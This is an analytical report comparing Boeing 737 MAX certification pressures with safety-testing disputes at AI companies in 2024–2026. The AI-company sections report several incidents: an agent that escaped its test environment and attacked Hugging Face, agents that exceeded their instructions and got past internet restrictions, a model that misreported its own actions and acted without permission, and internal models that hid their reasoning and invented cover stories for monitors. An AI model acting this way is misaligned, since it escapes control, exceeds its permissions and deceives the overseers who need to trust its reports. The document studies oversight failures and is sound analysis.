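Delegated certification lets a manufacturer's employees make safety findings on a regulator's behalf. Boeing has held this authority from the FAA since 2009. Its authorised representatives, also called unit members, check whether designs and finished aircraft comply with the FAA's rules. This lets the FAA rely on engineers who know the aircraft well and save its own specialists for the riskiest parts. But Boeing pays the representatives, and one who finds a fault may delay a delivery. The FAA also depends largely on Boeing to learn which parts are risky.

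### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

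The MAX had two sensors for this angle, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. The FAA (2021) listed both the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues in its review.

On 28 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention that step in the maintenance log, and the crew who flew the same aircraft the next day did not know about it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on that flight, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing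 157.

### Boeing executives and Boeing engineers

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, had clocks installed in the senior managers' conference room to count down to the first time workers powered up the aircraft and to its first flight. Leverkuhn told the committee that the clocks were an "excitement generator", but also that "the value of a day" was a mantra on the programme. A clock alone is weak evidence of undue pressure, since any large project needs a schedule and Leverkuhn said he also wanted the work to be thorough. Boeing's decision in 2012 to cut 2,000 hours of avionics regression testing to save money is more worrying. This testing checks that changes to the electronics have not broken anything. However, the committee's finding does not link the cut to MCAS.

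Boeing's aim of avoiding simulator training had a clearer effect on the design. Airlines would save money if pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course. In a 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million per MAX, so the discount would have taken 7% to 8% of it. Boeing might have lost more if the training requirement had made the MAX less attractive to other airlines.

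In 2013, an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, which estimates an aircraft's speed from satellite positioning, the angle of attack and other data when the usual instruments fail. A Boeing technical pilot warned that making it standard would probably jeopardise the training goal. The following year, an internal Boeing document recommended the system for the MAX, noting that the 737 was the only Boeing model that could not replace false air data on its displays. According to an engineer's internal complaint, staff raised the idea three times with managers, who rejected it because of cost and training. Leverkuhn said he first learned of the proposal from news reports.

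It is uncertain whether synthetic airspeed would have prevented either crash. The committee thought it might have helped the Lion Air crew work out that a sensor had failed, but the Ethiopian crew diagnosed the problem correctly and still lost control. The episode is better evidence that the training goal restricted the design than that leaving out synthetic airspeed caused any deaths.

After the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, schedule pressure shifted to the factory in Renton, Washington, where output peaked at 52 aircraft a month. By June 2018, more than three dozen unfinished aircraft stood outside waiting for parts, and workers were doing jobs out of sequence, which makes mistakes more likely. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant, wrote to the 737's general manager that "all my internal warning bells are going off". When they met five weeks later, Pierson said the military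 would halt production over such problems. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production after the meeting.

The Lion Air sensor that failed was a refurbished part. A mechanic in Indonesia had installed it the day before the crash, ahead of the flight on which the first emergency occurred. Haste at Renton does not explain the sensor's failure, and the flaw in MCAS was in its design. Pierson's concern about quality was still reasonable. In January 2024, a panel came off another MAX in flight, and the FAA limited Boeing's production.

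### Boeing and the FAA

Boeing influenced the FAA mainly by controlling what the agency knew. In June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. Reviewers look less closely at something that seems familiar, so this description narrowed the FAA's review, much as ReGen's choice of a quicker route had narrowed the review of its knee implant.

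In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to share those documents.

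In March 2016, Leverkuhn and the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a change that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the change until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed after the change was made.

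Teal told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had responded so slowly. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had formal authority and his engineers had real authority. But some engineers who saw the danger could not get the design changed. A representative asked in 2015 whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight, a representative again raised the effect of faulty readings, but colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concern, and the FAA never heard about it.

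Boeing publicly promised in July 2014 that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, although the FAA was still questioning this. The FAA provisionally agreed in August 2016 and estimated that a computer course would take about two hours. In March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote of a possible simulator requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". The message shows a willingness to fight regulators, but he wrote it seven months after the FAA's provisional decision, so it cannot explain that decision.

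Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Among those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey took place almost two years before the first crash, so hindsight could not have affected the answers. But Boeing ran it, so frightened employees may have kept quiet. The percentages also do not show whether anyone pressured the representatives who worked on MCAS.

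The committee acknowledged that not every failure to inform the FAA broke a rule. The FAA could also have asked more questions. An international panel found that the agency had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they knew too little about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

### FAA managers and FAA specialists

FAA managers also overrode their own specialists. In the committee's documented example, which concerns Boeing's 787 Dreamliner rather than the MAX, FAA technical experts judged that the design did not adequately protect the aircraft against lightning, but their managers sided with Boeing. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee said that several career officials had documented similar decisions. Their complaint is consistent with the FAA's own staff survey.

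The managers may have had sound reasons for accepting the 787's design, and that case was unrelated to the MAX crashes. With MCAS, the FAA's specialists mostly lacked the information they needed to object, so managers had few objections to overrule.

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people, unless Boeing fixed MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. If the fleet flew for 30 to 45 years, 15 crashes would mean one every two or three years, so officials may have thought the risk over a few months was small. The second crash came three months later. A year after the FAA made the estimate, its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details.

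### Schedule pressure or mistaken assumptions

The inquiries agree on most of the technical failures but give pressure different weight. The House committee's majority staff listed production pressure first among their five themes and argued that concerns about cost and schedule had undermined the MAX's safety. But they also blamed mistaken assumptions about pilots, Boeing's secrecy and weak oversight by the FAA, and did not estimate how much each contributed.

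The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, focused on how Boeing and the FAA had assessed MCAS. In a passage quoted by Reuters, it found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". The FAA therefore could not properly judge Boeing's plans for certifying the system, AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's authorised representatives, but this was one finding among many.

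*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general treated undue pressure mainly as a continuing problem in the Boeing unit to which the FAA delegated certification work, and doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future dangers there.

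There is little evidence that Boeing ran out of time to test MCAS. Its staff had the simulator result more than four years before certification, and they raised the problems with the sensor and the repeated commands while there was still time to act. More time for testing would have helped only if someone had used it to examine what happened when the sensor failed. Boeing never repeated its analysis of sensor failure after the 2016 redesign. Doing so would probably have revealed the hazard, so the release was premature.

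The evidence that the training goal mattered is stronger. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction quickly, and federal guidance contained a similar assumption, so Boeing's engineers might have made this mistake without any commercial pressure. But the 2012 test gave them a reason to question the assumption. Acting on that doubt could have meant training pilots in simulators, which executives had promised customers they could avoid. Pressure may therefore have done the most harm by discouraging people from correcting the assumption. The inquiries cannot prove this because they had no similar programme without the training goal to compare with the MAX.

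### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command, as MCAS did. It also requires the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects for its delegated unit.

The law prohibits interference with these employees. It defines interference as blatant or egregious behaviour, such as threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence their work improperly, or as giving them other duties that conflict with that work. This definition is narrower than undue pressure. It covers a manager who shouts at a representative, but may be harder to apply to one who quietly passes the representative over for promotion.

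Congress also told the FAA to require manufacturers to adopt a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. The system must include a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's highest priority, which is hard to enforce. In August 2023, Boeing changed its own policy from calling safety its "top priority" to calling it its "foundation". Product safety determined only about 4% of its executives' annual bonus for 2022.

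### Fear of retaliation in 2024

The law also created a panel of outside experts, FAA staff, airline employees and union representatives to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and published 27 findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* in February 2024.

By then, Boeing had taken a step towards independent technical authority by reorganising its delegated unit and giving representatives new supervisors. The panel found that this had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. Managers outside the unit could still affect representatives' salaries and their ranking for layoffs. Some representatives had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Others said that, after concerns about interference, their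 managers had behaved differently or they had been reassigned without asking to be.

Boeing's reporting system had similar weaknesses. A manager who set an employee's pay might also investigate that employee's safety complaint, and some employees hesitated to report for that reason. Many doubted that Boeing's reporting programme, Speak Up, would keep them anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. The panel relied mainly on interviews and did not estimate how many employees had suffered retaliation. It asked Boeing for measurements showing whether the reforms to the delegated unit worked, but Boeing provided none.

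The panel also heard of cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's own representatives without consulting either. In those cases, the representatives had evidently taken a position their employer disliked. A regulator's managers can sometimes be more accommodating to a manufacturer than the manufacturer's own delegates are. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including one to require managers to consult the oversight team before settling such disputes.

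### Tighter design reviews and restored delegation

The FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's delegated authority. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Each certificate, issued at the end of production, confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA approves the design separately, and it missed the danger of MCAS during that approval.

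In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. From 29 September, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft again, alternating weeks with its own inspectors. That month, it also sought $3.1 million in fines from Boeing over alleged safety violations, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, after finding that Boeing's inspections and its own had produced comparable results over eight months. It had also gradually raised the MAX production limit from 38 to 47 a month, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

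Alternating the inspections was a sensible test because both groups examined aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare the results, and may have been more careful than they will be in later years. The FAA says it will use the time saved to watch production more closely, but another inspector general's audit found weaknesses in how it identifies and resolves production faults at Boeing, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

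Design reviews became much more demanding. The FAA (2026) approved a smaller model, the MAX 7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. It had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots would respond. Boeing had to change the flight-control software and the warning system, and redesign an anti-ice system that could have overheated the engine inlet and weakened the structure around it. Airlines waited years for the aircraft. The time spent on the anti-ice hazard was needed, though some of the other delay may not have been. In October, the FAA certified the larger MAX 10, which triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

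### How far the case applies to AI

Boeing's authorised representatives resemble an AI company's internal testers because both assess a product that their employer wants to sell. Executives at an AI company could also approve a model without knowing what the testers had found, or describe a new ability as a small extension of an old one. But internal AI testers usually don't act on a regulator's behalf, so they don't have the representatives' legal authority or the protection of the 2020 law.

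Aircraft certification also had published standards. Investigators could compare the test pilot's 10-second response time with the four seconds in federal guidance, and MCAS's behaviour with Boeing's own requirement that it not interfere with recovery from a dive. AI companies mostly set their own danger thresholds and can revise them, so an investigator may have no outside standard for judging a shortened test. Published standards would make this easier, but they would not guarantee safety. The FAA and Boeing followed the established process for the MAX, and the FAA still approved a dangerous aircraft.

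The harm was also unusually easy to trace. Two aircraft of the same new model crashed in similar ways, and flight data linked both crashes to the same software. Congress could then obtain engineers' emails about it. If criminals use an AI model to plan a cyberattack, investigators may never learn which model they used, let alone whether another week of testing would have exposed the danger. The lack of comparable findings about AI companies is therefore only weak evidence that pressure on their testers has done no harm.

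## Reported disputes inside AI companies

Congress obtained Boeing's emails and published many of them. Outsiders know much less about how AI companies decide that they have tested enough. Most of the published accounts concern OpenAI, so they give a poor picture of the industry.

### From months to days

In July 2024, the Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, a model it launched that May, into about a week. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, the company sent invitations to a launch party before the safety team had run its tests, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The invitations suggest that executives expected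 GPT-4o to pass, but don't show whether anyone would have postponed the launch if it had failed, or what a second week of tests would have found.

The Financial Times alleged in April 2025 that OpenAI's testers had only days to test a new model called o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competition from Meta, Google and xAI. One said that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing, Windows Central reports. A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought the company should have been growing more cautious.

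The sources also objected to what OpenAI tested. The company had promised to train special versions of its models to see how much they could be made to help with tasks such as making biological weapons. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. Some tests also used checkpoints, which are versions saved before training ends, so testers might never examine the version released to the public.

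OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI described the checkpoints as nearly identical to the final models and pointed out that no standard required the specially trained versions.

The efficiency argument may be partly right, but the cut in testing time is very large. In the simple model of testing time, going from six months to one week leaves the chance of missing a hazard unchanged only if testers find hazards about 26 times as fast. Automation might achieve that where a computer can grade the answers, but it helps less when experts have to probe a model by hand. However, six months may have been longer than GPT-4 needed, since OpenAI had little experience with such tests at the time. Outsiders could judge the efficiency claim if OpenAI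 ran its automated tests on GPT-4 and published how quickly they revealed what testers took two months to find.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks for testing, and some also complained about money. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws.

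An overseer can grant a request for another week of testing, but the extra time is of little use if the technical team lacks the resources to run the tests.

Axios does not name the models or the testers who lost time, and its article includes no reply from the companies. The complaint is credible because several people made it, but it lacks the detail needed to calculate how much testing time has shrunk.

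Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that the period just before release no longer matters most, because a model with unintended aims could do harm during training or the company's own tests. An incident at OpenAI the previous week had made his argument hard to dismiss.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In mid-July 2026, an AI agent (a program that lets a model take actions by itself) left its test environment at OpenAI and got onto the internet. It then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent used two OpenAI models, according to the Inquirer, and nobody had told it to leave the test environment.

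Two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months earlier, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In emails that the newspaper saw, they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no further security.

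The employees were complaining about how safely OpenAI ran its tests, not how long the tests lasted. Longer testing could even add to the danger, because a model that can escape from a test would have more chances to do so. The executives' answer still looks like undue pressure, because a release date has no bearing on whether the monitoring was good enough.

OpenAI's own publications support part of the employees' account. In its August post on pacing development, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models could use tools. In September, it estimated that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which implies that not all of them were active during the test. Testers often switch off some safeguards, but they can usually still watch a model closely and keep it off the internet without distorting the results.

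*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story, includes the company's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognised that it needed to improve faster. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and security chief, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved.

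Without the full emails, outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have caught the agent, or whether the executives understood how serious the weakness was. The warning does not seem to have been isolated. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces internal concerns about the company's security practices back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

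### What OpenAI held back in August and September 2026

OpenAI delayed its own work several times after the attack. It reported on 18 August that it had immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company said it did this because of the attack and its early findings about Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

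During the pause, OpenAI isolated its research systems more thoroughly, extended its monitoring and attacked its own defences to look for weaknesses. It said this work came at great cost and delayed its research. The new monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. It also confirmed that it was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI launched Astra two days later, giving a limited set of organisations access first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

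Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development in response to safety concerns. Shepparton News reported that the company did not answer questions about when the two weeks began. The pause followed a public embarrassment, and more than 1,000 tech workers had signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's executives would do if only their own testers objected.

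In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026), attributes the pause more specifically to an agent that got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions to put questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI said its new monitoring flagged the incident within 15 minutes.

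A few days later, on 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Company researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but compared with its predecessor, it was less truthful with users about what it had done and more likely to continue without permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and after release, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*.

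The cancellation is better evidence than the August pause that testers can stop a release at OpenAI. The company found the problems in its own tests, before the public had seen the model. It also cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference, where it had introduced new models in the past. But after the summer's incidents, another misbehaving agent would have been very damaging to the company, so similar test results in a quieter year might not have stopped a release.

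Withholding GPT-6.1 also had a downside for users. Jain acknowledged a trade-off, since a model that stays strictly within its permissions may also give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 had improved at working past obstacles, and users did not get that improvement. Among the academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez also welcomed it but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Without the test results, outsiders can't rule out that the delay was needless, although that seems unlikely given that the model misreported its own actions.

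### A resignation and three dismissals

On 3 October, the Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

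Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to adopt overlapping protections like those in nuclear plants and airports, and that he doubted new laws would be enough without a better science of controlling AI agents.

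There is a reasonable case for iterative deployment, because some hazards appear only when many people use a product, and no realistic testing period would reveal them. But an agent that attacks a hospital's computers may do its damage before anyone can respond.

Robinson's experience and willingness to be named give his account more weight than an anonymous quotation, but the Reuters article does not identify a launch for which executives cut testing short, or a hazard his team missed as a result. He may have seen such cases and been unable to describe them. His essay is good evidence that a senior safety employee thought the pace was too fast, but weaker evidence that any particular release was premature.

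OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the allegation concerned sharing it with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied this and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that they believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the decision had nothing to do with their raising concerns.

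Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule to raise a genuine concern. The public does not know what the researchers shared or whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing by others. If colleagues have become more reluctant to speak, future testers may keep quiet about a short testing window, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### Doubts about unreleased models

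In November, more than two dozen anonymous sources described a wider disagreement at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or invented cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, while others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

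Employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It added that it had delayed an early stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

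Mills does not report what share of employees held these views, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' staff. The companies had also not released the models in question, so the sources were describing a decision they feared. Staff and executives held fairly similar views of the danger. Anthropic's head of alignment research had said publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and Altman had endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. The anonymous employees doubted that their leaders would act on that view when a release was worth a great deal of money.

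More testing time would not necessarily make a model safer. If researchers have no reliable way to control the model, another month of tests may only confirm that they can't control it. An overseer who allows the extra month and then launches anyway has only delayed the hazard.

### Safety policies and competition

Both companies have changed their safety policies to take account of rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to ensure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

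Anthropic's original policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The third version, from February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pausing on its own. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safeguards.

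Such reasoning holds for misuse but not for accidents. In the earlier example, the simple model of testing time gave a best length of testing of 4.6 weeks. If a rival's AI model already lets criminals do half of the harm that the new one would make possible, the new one adds only half as much harm, and the best length falls to 3.2 weeks. This is because a criminal who already has one dangerous tool gains less from a second. But if two companies each run agents that might accidentally attack an outside computer system, the second company's agents add their own risk to the first's.

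Another danger is that the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. Its release gives a second company a reason to test less, and that company's release gives a third the same reason. OpenAI's promise to check and announce any change would slow this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the change was justified.

The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the abilities that the framework tracks, so OpenAI's testers had less to examine. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether the company was chasing revenue. A safety researcher unconnected with OpenAI thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release and the company can forbid harmful uses in its terms of service. If the researcher is right, dropping the tests saved time and lost little evidence.

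The events of 2026 made company policy more cautious. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release, and that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. After Anthropic's stock-market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough in the models' safety, and promised not to yield to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

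### Disclosed testing windows

Public figures for the length of safety tests are scarce, and they measure different things.

| Model | Who did the work | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Staff and outside testers | Six months | Financial Times |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's safety team | About a week | Anonymous staff, through the Washington Post |
| o3, 2025 | Staff and outside testers | Days, sometimes less than a week | Anonymous testers, through the Financial Times |
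| gpt-oss, 2025 | Outside reviewers of OpenAI's methods | Several weeks | OpenAI |
| Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | 27 days from the first finding of possible critical danger to launch | OpenAI's dates and Axios |
| Unnamed models, 2026 | Outside evaluators | Days, where they once had weeks | Anonymous testers, through Axios |

Anyone can download the parameters of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so the company could not withdraw them after release. OpenAI's researchers retrained the models to see how dangerous an attacker could make them, and outside experts reviewed the method. OpenAI says it changed the retraining on the reviewers' advice, and it published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. The reviewers did not repeat the experiments, which would have taken far more computing power than most of them have.

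The Astra figure is not a full testing window either. OpenAI had begun testing before that first finding on 7 August, and it spent part of the following weeks building safeguards. The table does not establish that testing windows shrank to days in 2025 and then recovered. Critics supplied most of the short figures, OpenAI supplied the longer recent ones, and both had an interest in the numbers they chose to disclose.

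### What leaks leave out

Tests that finish on schedule rarely make the news, because testers who had enough time have no reason to call a journalist and few editors would print the story. If a company made 20 release decisions in a year and testers objected to two, the public would probably hear only about those two. Differences between companies are also hard to interpret. OpenAI may have more disputes than Google or xAI, or its staff may be more willing to talk about them.

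Leaks probably also underrepresent needless testing delays. A product manager who thinks testers wasted a month has little to gain from telling a reporter, because the complaint would sound reckless after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

Confidentiality hides other disputes. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 make the terms of its agreement with an outside tester confidential. If those terms include the length of the testing period, the tester may need permission to disclose it. The restriction expires after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, so a tester who had too little time with a model in 2026 might have to wait until 2028 to say so, when the model will probably be obsolete. Employees can speak sooner if they are willing to risk their jobs, which may be why the most detailed on-the-record criticism of OpenAI's pace came from a former employee.

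## Governments that shorten, lengthen or redirect AI testing

AI companies set most testing windows themselves. In 2026, the US government began to influence how long testers had with new models, which testers saw them first and when companies could release them. Its interventions pushed in different directions. The White House shortened a planned period of government testing in June, but ten days after the president approved the change, the Commerce Department forced a company to withdraw two models already on sale.

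### From 90 days to 30

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced cybersecurity abilities, which hackers could also use. Officials from several departments then spent weeks negotiating an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies. Under their draft, companies could volunteer to let security agencies test their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support.

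President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. Since the previous evening, he had spoken to Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, xAI chief executive Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reported that the three persuaded the White House to drop the order with help from sympathetic officials, including some in the vice president's office. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for this, according to PYMNTS.

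The objectors argued that government testing would slow American companies in their race with China. Trump gave the same reason, telling reporters that the order "gets in the way" when the United States was leading. A source told Axios that the order was unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted" (doomers are people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe).

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to the May draft, except that the 90 days had become 30. *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* (LaCasse) cites press reports that senior officials had split into three camps over AI policy. Sacks favoured innovation with few restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models that foreign adversaries could use as weapons. The White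 House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary wanted a voluntary first look, which the order largely set up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the signed version "gets the balance right".

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified set of tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days here and the 90 days in the other version are both maximums, so a company could offer two days, or none, under either. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does.

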